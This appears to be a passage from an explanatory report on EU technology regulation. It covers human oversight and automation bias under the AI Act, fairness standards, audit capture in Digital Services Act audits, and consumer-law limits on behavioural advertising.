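|---|---|---|
| One checker | 10% | 10% |
| Both of two checkers | 1% | 19% |
| At least two of three checkers | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Requiring two people to agree on a match reduces false matches but increases missed ones, while requiring a majority of three reduces both. The Act's wording seems to allow a two-out-of-three rule, since it requires confirmation by at least two people. But if a false match leads to an arrest and a missed one only to a delay, the two-person rule may still be better.

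### Automation bias in the AI Act

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) ask why the Act names automation bias but no other bias. To their knowledge, no earlier EU law had explicitly mentioned a cognitive bias. The legislative history explains little. The European Parliament had warned that people might trust AI more than their own judgement, and had referred to experiments, but the Act's recitals do not repeat this. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the choice makes sense if lawmakers worry more about people wrongly following a machine than wrongly overruling it, because only the first mistake shifts power to the machine.

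That preference could lead a provider that wants to be sure of complying to design warnings that make overseers too suspicious. A welfare claimant whom the system had correctly accepted might then lose the benefit because a caseworker wrongly doubted the decision.

Article 14 of the Act also makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the bias also depends on tiredness, workload, training and whether overseers have to answer for their decisions. The deployer controls much of this, yet Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read the two articles together, so that deployers must deal with the causes within their control. They also fear that providers will just add a warning to the manual, which they think would not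 be enough because the Act requires oversight to be effective and a warning may change nothing.

Proving a breach would be difficult. A caseworker who approved a single wrongful rejection may have deferred to the system, or may have read the file carefully and still made a mistake. Psychologists usually need many decisions, and often an experiment, to tell the difference, and recreating the office's working conditions for a trial would probably cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the training materials or use the time stamps to check whether the caseworker had time to read the file.

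A court would also need to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a hiring system's provider treats selection as fair if each group's success rate is at least 80 per cent of the highest group's. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system picks three women and four men. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so the system fails the provider's test by one candidate. An overseer might still reasonably judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law depends more on context than on a fixed ratio. If nobody can agree whether the overseer should have stepped in, it is hard to prove that bias stopped the overseer from doing so.

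The two authors want harmonised standards to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including biases the Act leaves out. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to keep up with the evidence. The most rigorous version would require testing every oversight scheme for automation bias. They doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies would accept the cost, and suggest a checklist verified by psychologists as an alternative. They chose standards because they thought the Act was unlikely to be amended. The EU amended it a year later but left the wording on automation bias unchanged.

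Better standards would not help with systems that fall outside the high-risk category. A provider can exempt some systems by judging that they pose no significant risk, for example because they are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that such a system can still influence people through automation bias. EU data protection law is more realistic. In its *SCHUFA* judgment on credit scoring, the Court of Justice held that a decision can count as automated if it depends decisively on an automated score, even when a person has the formal power to decide. A deployer could therefore follow the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making an automated decision under data protection law.

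### Are people up to the job?

Green raises a more fundamental objection than these legal gaps. In a 2022 survey of policies requiring human oversight, he concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the tasks these policies give them. They rely on algorithms too much or too little, and they are bad at judging when a prediction is accurate. An organisation usually introduces an algorithm because it does a task better than people can, then asks those same people to spot its mistakes. Green fears that oversight will create a false sense of security, and doubts that training can correct these failings.

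Later evidence mostly supports him. Laux summarises it with the psychologist Markus Langer and Kevin Baum in *Human oversight of AI*, an In-Mind article for a general audience. They draw on a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and a 2025 paper by Rieger and colleagues, and report that people struggle to tell good outputs from bad ones, especially as AI improves. They also report that where AI is better than people at a task, adding a person tends to make its decisions less accurate. They mention some promising cases but think there is only limited evidence that oversight reduces risk.

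Their example is a hospital AI that diagnoses 90 per cent of patients correctly, while doctors manage 80 per cent. Out of 1,000 patients, the AI gets 100 wrong. If the doctors needlessly overrule 5 per cent of its 900 correct diagnoses, they introduce 45 errors, so they have to correct more than 45 of the AI's mistakes to improve on the AI alone. If the AI's accuracy rises to 99 per cent, the same rate of needless overruling introduces about 50 errors, and the doctors have only ten mistakes to correct.

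The doctors may still be useful, because some errors are more serious than others. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight as reducing both the likelihood and the severity of harm. Doctors who caught two misdiagnoses that would have killed someone could be worth having even if they made average accuracy slightly worse, but a study that measured only accuracy would not measure that benefit.

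Two other findings are harder to answer. Using AI may weaken the skills that overseers need. Gaube and colleagues cite a 2025 study of doctors performing colonoscopies that points to this risk, though the study was observational and cannot prove that AI was the cause. Gaube and colleagues also accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems in which several AI agents interact, and that these systems may need limits built in before use.

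Their framework therefore spreads oversight over several layers. A radiologist might correct one patient's report, while a developer watches for falling accuracy across thousands of scans and a compliance officer can order retraining. This resembles Laux's distinction between first-degree and second-degree oversight, but here the later layers can change the system as well as past decisions. The team tried the framework on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. They found it helped them describe who was responsible for what in each case, but they did not measure whether it reduced harm.

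### Testing the overseers

Laux accepts much of Green's diagnosis but does not want to give up human control. He replies that the size of the problem varies with the system and the overseer's role, so institutions should test each arrangement and design it to prevent the worst failures. He also wants standards to require providers or deployers to disclose how well their overseers perform.

The part of this reply about design is weaker than the part about testing. Green's objection is mainly about competence, and Laux is least sure that his principles will help there. Accountability and transparency can expose poor oversight, but they do not give a doctor the skill to recognise a bad diagnosis. The principle of justification answers the objection most directly, and its requirement for evidence comes from Green.

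Testing at least looks feasible. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2023) reports an experiment on people who label images for training AI. Each of the 307 participants looked at 100 photographs of building entrances and decided whether a wheelchair user would face a barrier. Some received a vague standard, that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without another person's help. Others received precise rules about steps, ramps and handrails, or an incomplete version of those rules. About half could earn a £3 bonus on top of £4.50 if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct.

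| Condition | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Vague standard | 74.9% |
| Incomplete rules | 76.8% |
| Full rules | 85.6% |
| No bonus | 78.2% |
| Bonus | 80.1% |

The group with both full rules and a bonus was the most accurate, at 86.7 per cent according to the results section, though the abstract gives 87.5 per cent. Full rules helped most on entrances that did have a barrier, where mistakes matter most, raising accuracy from 60 to 76 per cent. Participants with full rules took longer over each image, 2.95 seconds against 2.56.

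The gain from rules is probably smaller than it looks, because the researchers used the same rules to decide which answers were correct. A participant given the vague standard who accepted a ramp without a handrail would be marked wrong under a rule they had never seen. Laux and colleagues reply that people with the full rules still made mistakes, and that they based the rules on German building codes, but the experiment still partly measured whether participants knew the researchers' definition.

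The study also tested annotators rather than overseers, so it cannot show that clearer instructions or better pay would make oversight effective. The authors conclude, more modestly, that researchers can test this kind of work cheaply, as they paid participants at most about £1,850 in total. They find this encouraging for proposals to require such tests before anyone deploys a high-risk system.

A welfare office could do something similar by adding old cases with known errors to its caseworkers' files and counting how many of the errors they catch. The AI Act does not explicitly require this, and someone would still have to set the pass mark. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says that defining clear standards for effective oversight is an unsolved problem. The test would work for mistakes such as a misread income, where the office knows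 the right answer, but much less well for fairness, where the office would first have to decide whose answer counts as right.

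## Can standards, audits and consumer law check powerful technology companies?

Before anyone can test an AI system for fairness, someone has to decide what fairness means. The AI Act requires providers to look for bias in their data but, as *Standardised bias?* explains, leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards. In *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) ask what standards bodies should do with "hard normative questions" such as what counts as fair. Answering these questions requires choosing one interpretation of a value, such as equality, or trading off competing interests.

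### Why not let the standards bodies decide?

Laux and his co-authors argue that standards bodies have no democratic authority to answer the questions themselves. Industry has great influence over them, their discussions are technical, and the public hardly takes part. A general standard may also be the wrong place to answer them, because which distribution of errors is fair depends on who is applying and what for. Even people appointed to think about ethics found it hard to agree. The 52 members of the Commission's expert group on AI spent nine months on their guidelines and could not settle on "red lines", uses of AI that the EU should never allow.

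The bodies could instead follow the existing consensus in law and international agreements. The authors expect them to choose this, because the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a worldwide federation of national standards bodies, has done so before. When ISO planned a standard on social responsibility, its consumer committee wanted one that would allow certification. An advisory group with members from business, labour and civil society replied that ISO had no authority to set social obligations. The finished standard, ISO 26000, offers only guidance, and nobody can certify a company against it.

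Even following consensus nearly failed, because the drafters wanted to include the precautionary principle and governments disagreed about whether precautions had to be cost-effective. Some governments feared that their own experts' behaviour in the drafting group might count as evidence of what international law required. After they intervened, the text mostly kept to well-accepted principles.

ISO has been similarly cautious about AI. Its report on bias describes ways to measure fairness but does not define it. Another ISO report says that AI that takes over a human task should perform no worse than people, but does not specify whether this refers to speed, accuracy or reliability. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, does allow certification but lets each organisation define its own requirements for data quality.

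If a European standard were this vague, a provider could follow it, choose a convenient definition of fairness and still be presumed to have complied with the law. Laux and colleagues also expect some of the hardest choices to fall to the people using the system, who may then be blamed for its failures.

### What disclosure would show

Laux and his co-authors propose "ethical disclosure by default". A standard would set minimum requirements for testing, documentation and public reporting, but not ethical thresholds. Deployers, people affected by the system, civil society groups, lawyers, courts and regulators could ask for the results and judge them in context. Laux and his co-authors compare this to how hospitals and universities already handle ethical dilemmas.

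The welfare office shows why it matters who picks the fairness test. Imagine that 1,000 people apply from each of two districts, and that the system correctly rejects everyone who is ineligible but also rejects some people who are eligible:

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible applicants | 800 | 400 |
| Eligible applicants rejected | 80 | 40 |
| All applicants rejected | 280 | 640 |
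| Chance that an eligible person is rejected | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that a rejection is wrong | 29% | 6% |

A provider could truthfully report that eligible people face the same risk of being wrongly rejected in both districts. But a rejection in District A is almost five times as likely to be wrong. Under disclosure by default, a standard could require the provider to report both figures. The office might then have caseworkers recheck every rejection in District A, and an advice centre there could encourage people to appeal. If someone sued, a judge would decide whether the difference amounted to discrimination.

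Standards bodies still make a partly moral decision when they choose the tests. If they do not require results by district, for example, nobody will see the differences between districts. Laux and his co-authors accept that nobody can predict which tests will be most useful, so they want a broad range.

The legal obstacle is harder to get around. Laux and his co-authors acknowledge that their proposal goes beyond the Act's reporting duties, but harmonised standards are voluntary, so a provider who dislikes the disclosure rules could try to show compliance another way. The office could also receive the figures and do nothing.

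The European standards are more than a year late. The Commission requested them in May 2023 from two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. *Balancing Security and Privacy* gives the deadline as 30 April 2025, but the standards were still not ready in July 2026, when lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties.

### Auditors who depend on their clients

Disclosure also depends on somebody checking that the information is accurate. *Taming the Few* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2021) examines this problem for the largest online platforms. Two EU laws that were still proposals when the paper was written now regulate these platforms.

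The Digital Markets Act deals with competition. It bars "gatekeepers", companies whose services other businesses need to reach customers, from favouring their own products. *Power contestation and regulation in digital platform ecosystems* gives the main thresholds as either €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover or a market value of €75 billion, plus 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. The first gatekeepers, designated in 2023, were Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. They must give the Commission an independently audited description of how they profile consumers.

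The Digital Services Act deals with harm to society, such as the spread of illegal content. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million people in the EU each month, about 10 per cent of the population. These companies must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" their services create, and an independent auditor must check their compliance every year. The Commission extended these rules to ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit in August 2026, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*. They have until the end of December to comply.

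*Taming the Few* criticises the focus on size because smaller platforms can also do serious harm. In an interview about the article (Laux and Sutcliffe 2022, *Powerful Platforms Should Be Regulated*), Laux gives the example of an election disinformation campaign on a platform with 20 million users. He accepts that the size threshold is partly pragmatic, since looking for systemic risks is expensive.

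The main risk discussed in the article is "audit capture". A few very large platforms choose and pay their auditors, so audit firms that want to be rehired have a reason to please them. Auditors also need the platform's data. Access to that data can make an academic's career, and an auditor with data science skills may hope for a job at the company under audit. Firms that please the platforms may become their regular auditors, until only a few firms are left.

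Laux compares this with credit rating agencies before the 2007–2008 financial crisis. Three agencies with over 90 per cent of the market gave inflated ratings to subprime mortgages. They also took their rivals' ratings into account, so their opinions were not independent of one another.

The remedies he discusses come mostly from financial auditing. The final Digital Services Act adopted only some of them:

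| Remedy | Model or proposal | Digital Services Act, Article 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Certain auditors must leave a client after seven years | Ten-year limit |
| Restrictions on other work | Two-year wait before taking a key management job at a former client | No such wait, but no related non-audit services for a year before or after the audit |
| Joint audits | French companies must appoint two firms | Not required |
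| Outside appointment | A regulator chooses the auditor | The platform chooses |

The Act also bans fees that depend on the audit's result. The CCP, a competition research centre at the University of East Anglia, called the independence criteria "solid" but warned that few firms could afford the high initial costs of acquiring the necessary expertise. The Commission later adopted more detailed rules on how a platform must verify its auditor's independence, according to EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*. This means that platforms vet their own auditors, even though they benefit from lenient ones.

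### What happened in the first audits

The new audit market is concentrated, much as Laux had feared. Albert (2025) reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, published in late 2024. Their 89 per cent share is close to the share the three rating agencies had. EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. X chose a smaller firm, FTI Consulting.

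Most of these auditors avoided difficult judgements. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY had agreed with Meta not to give opinions on legal interpretation. For example, the Act requires action against people who "frequently" post illegal content, and EY used Facebook's own definition of the word, which is at least seven violations in a year. EY, KPMG and Deloitte also declined to give any assurance about how the platforms' algorithms were designed and operated. This is a serious gap because recommendation algorithms are among the most likely sources of systemic risk.

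*Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) studied the reports of 19 platforms and search engines and found significant problems with how auditors verified the platforms' transparency practices.

Auditors gave no conclusion on four platforms' main systemic-risk duties because the Commission was already investigating those platforms. The auditors' industry group defends this practice, saying the Commission may have important evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that audit firms also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. Holznagel replies that the Act contains no such exception, and that an investigation is a reason for auditors to look harder.

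FTI did examine X more closely. Although the Commission was investigating the company, FTI reached negative conclusions on its handling of systemic risk, the only such conclusions in the first round of audits. X refused to follow FTI's recommendations, citing the investigation and uncertainty about the law. For the next audit, X hired BDO, a member of the industry group, and BDO withheld its conclusions on the matters under investigation. Of the 19 services, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

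This does not prove capture. The duties are new and vague, and an auditor unsure of the law might behave much like one who wants to keep a client. X may also comply less well than other platforms, as Holznagel points out. But FTI reached conclusions under the same rules, so the vagueness of the law cannot fully explain why the other auditors did not.

The case also shows a weakness in rotation as a remedy. X dropped the auditor that had criticised it after one year, and a limit on how long an auditor can serve would not prevent that. A fixed term during which the platform could not dismiss its auditor would help more, as would having the regulator appoint the auditor.

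If a regulator appointed the auditors, it would need staff who can judge their expertise, and Laux doubts that regulators have enough capacity to enforce the new laws. But choosing an auditor is much less work than doing the audit, and the annual supervision fee that platforms already pay the Commission could fund the selection. The small number of qualified firms is a harder problem, because a regulator would have to choose from the same few.

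Joint audits could help smaller firms enter the market. Forvis Mazars, an audit firm outside the largest four, cited *Taming the Few* when it asked the Commission to monitor concentration, though it would gain from a more open market. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, prefers to support investigators who have no contract with the platform. Such investigators are harder for the platform to influence, but they usually lack access to internal data.

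Outsiders can at least read what the auditors publish. Platforms released a third round of reports in late 2026, and *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a searchable library that lets researchers compare the reports across companies and years.

### Could the same happen to notified bodies?

When a biometric system needs a notified body under the AI Act, the provider normally chooses and pays that body, much as platforms do with their auditors. Notified bodies are under more public control than platform auditors. National authorities designate and monitor them, and each body must tell the others when it refuses an approval, which makes it harder for a provider to shop around. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public authority acts as the notified body, so the provider cannot choose.

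A small face-recognition company also has much less influence over its assessor than the few very large clients discussed in *Taming the Few* have over their auditors. But it may have a stronger reason to look for a lenient assessor, because a refusal keeps its product off the market, whereas X could keep operating after a negative audit.

A biometric provider that fully applies harmonised standards can also assess itself, as most other providers do, instead of using a notified body. If those standards are vague about fairness, the provider will both choose the definition of fairness and check its own compliance with it.

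### When is a targeted advert unfair?

Audits are meant to find problems across a whole service, while consumer law can deal with a single advert. In *Neutralizing Online Behavioural Advertising*, also published in 2021, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt argue that existing EU consumer law could control some of the worst uses of targeting. Advertisers infer people's personality, mood and interests from their online behaviour. They can use these inferences to show people things they want, but also to reach people when they are likely to make a mistake. Laux and his colleagues cite research linking extroversion with a willingness to overpay for investments.

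Advertising intermediaries, which auction space on websites to advertisers, can make this worse. Google runs both the leading exchange and the leading intermediaries that buyers and sellers use to trade on it. Laux and his co-authors draw on an economic model by Marotta, Zhang and Acquisti in which a monopoly intermediary chooses what to tell advertisers about consumers. If it reveals people's preferences, each advertiser bids high only for the people who suit its product, and competition in the auction weakens. The intermediary may therefore prefer to reveal how much people can afford instead. Consumers then face personalised prices without getting more relevant adverts.

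The main EU law here is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. It generally bans misleading or aggressive practices that are likely to make the average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. This consumer is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect", a legal ideal and not a statistical average. If a practice targets a particular group, courts can consider the average member of that group instead. The authors want courts to apply this version more strictly when the intermediary has market power, by asking two questions:

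- Are these consumers likely to see an advert that tries to exploit a predictable error?
- Would they probably also have seen relevant adverts that were not based on the same exploitative profile?

Suppose an investment company advertises a fund that costs €250 a year for every €10,000 invested, while similar funds cost €30. The advert states the fee correctly. The company pays to show it to people whose online behaviour suggests they are in an outgoing mood.

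Under the ordinary test, the advert would probably pass, because a reasonably careful person would read the fee and compare it with others. Under the stricter test, the court would start from the company's targeting, which suggests that the company expected these people to be less careful. If one intermediary controlled most of the advertising they saw, and the cheaper funds kept losing its auctions, they would be unlikely to see an alternative, and the advert would probably be unfair. If they regularly saw adverts for the cheaper funds too, it might still be lawful.

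### How strong is the case for a stricter test?

Targeting can match people with products they want, help new companies find customers, and sometimes bring lower prices to people with less money. Laux and his co-authors accept that its overall effect on consumers could be good or bad, so they reject a general ban. An intermediary could defend itself by showing that consumers still saw enough other adverts.

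A weaker part of the argument is its assumption that targeting works. Laux and his co-authors leave this as an open empirical question, but suggest that courts could assume targeted consumers behave as the advertiser predicted. The Directive makes this easier, since a practice only has to be *likely* to distort a decision. Still, an advertiser who paid for a prediction may have misread someone's mood, or the mood may not affect what they buy.

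Bringing market power into consumer law is also difficult. Competition authorities first define a market and then assess who dominates it, often using extensive economic evidence. A consumer court would have to do something similar for an advert, and the intermediary might learn only afterwards that it had broken the law. Laux and his co-authors reply that EU telecommunications law already gives companies with "significant market power" special duties, but telecoms regulators identify those companies in advance. Courts could reduce the uncertainty by applying the stricter test only to companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, although an overall designation would not show what a particular group of consumers saw.

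The final Digital Services Act took a simpler approach and banned some targeting outright. Platforms may not use profiling to target adverts at children, or use sensitive data such as health or religion to target adverts at anyone. An outgoing mood does not obviously count as sensitive data, so the investment advert could fall outside both bans. In July 2025 the Commission began consulting on a Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer law whose subjects include unfair personalisation.

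### Measuring what one person sees

A court applying the stricter test needs to know how narrow a consumer's choice has become. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, with Fabian Stephany and Chris Russell, proposed a measure of this in *The Concentration-after-Personalisation Index* (2022). The index treats each consumer as a separate market, measures how concentrated the offers shown to that person are, and averages the results.

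Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the sellers' market shares. Applied to *N* consumers, the calculation is:

(1/*N*) × Σᵢ Σⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ²

Here *s*ᵢⱼ is seller *j*'s share of the adverts that consumer *i* sees. Suppose four travel companies each buy a quarter of all adverts. Concentration across the whole market is then 4 × 0.25², or 0.25. If everyone sees all four companies equally often, the average concentration for individual consumers is also 0.25. But if each person sees only one company, that average rises to 1, the value for a monopoly, while concentration across the whole market stays at 0.25.

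A high score is not always bad, since someone who sees only the cheapest company also scores 1. The index can therefore help answer the question about alternatives, but it cannot show whether an advert exploits an error.

It also needs data on what each person saw, which the platforms hold. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to publish a repository of their adverts, including the main criteria used for targeting, and Laux and his co-authors hoped in 2021 that this might give courts all the information they needed. But the repositories contain only total audience figures, not records of what each person saw. Outside checks on them have also been uneven. In the first round of audits, KPMG gave no conclusion on TikTok's repository because of the Commission's investigation. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, including those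 on its repository.
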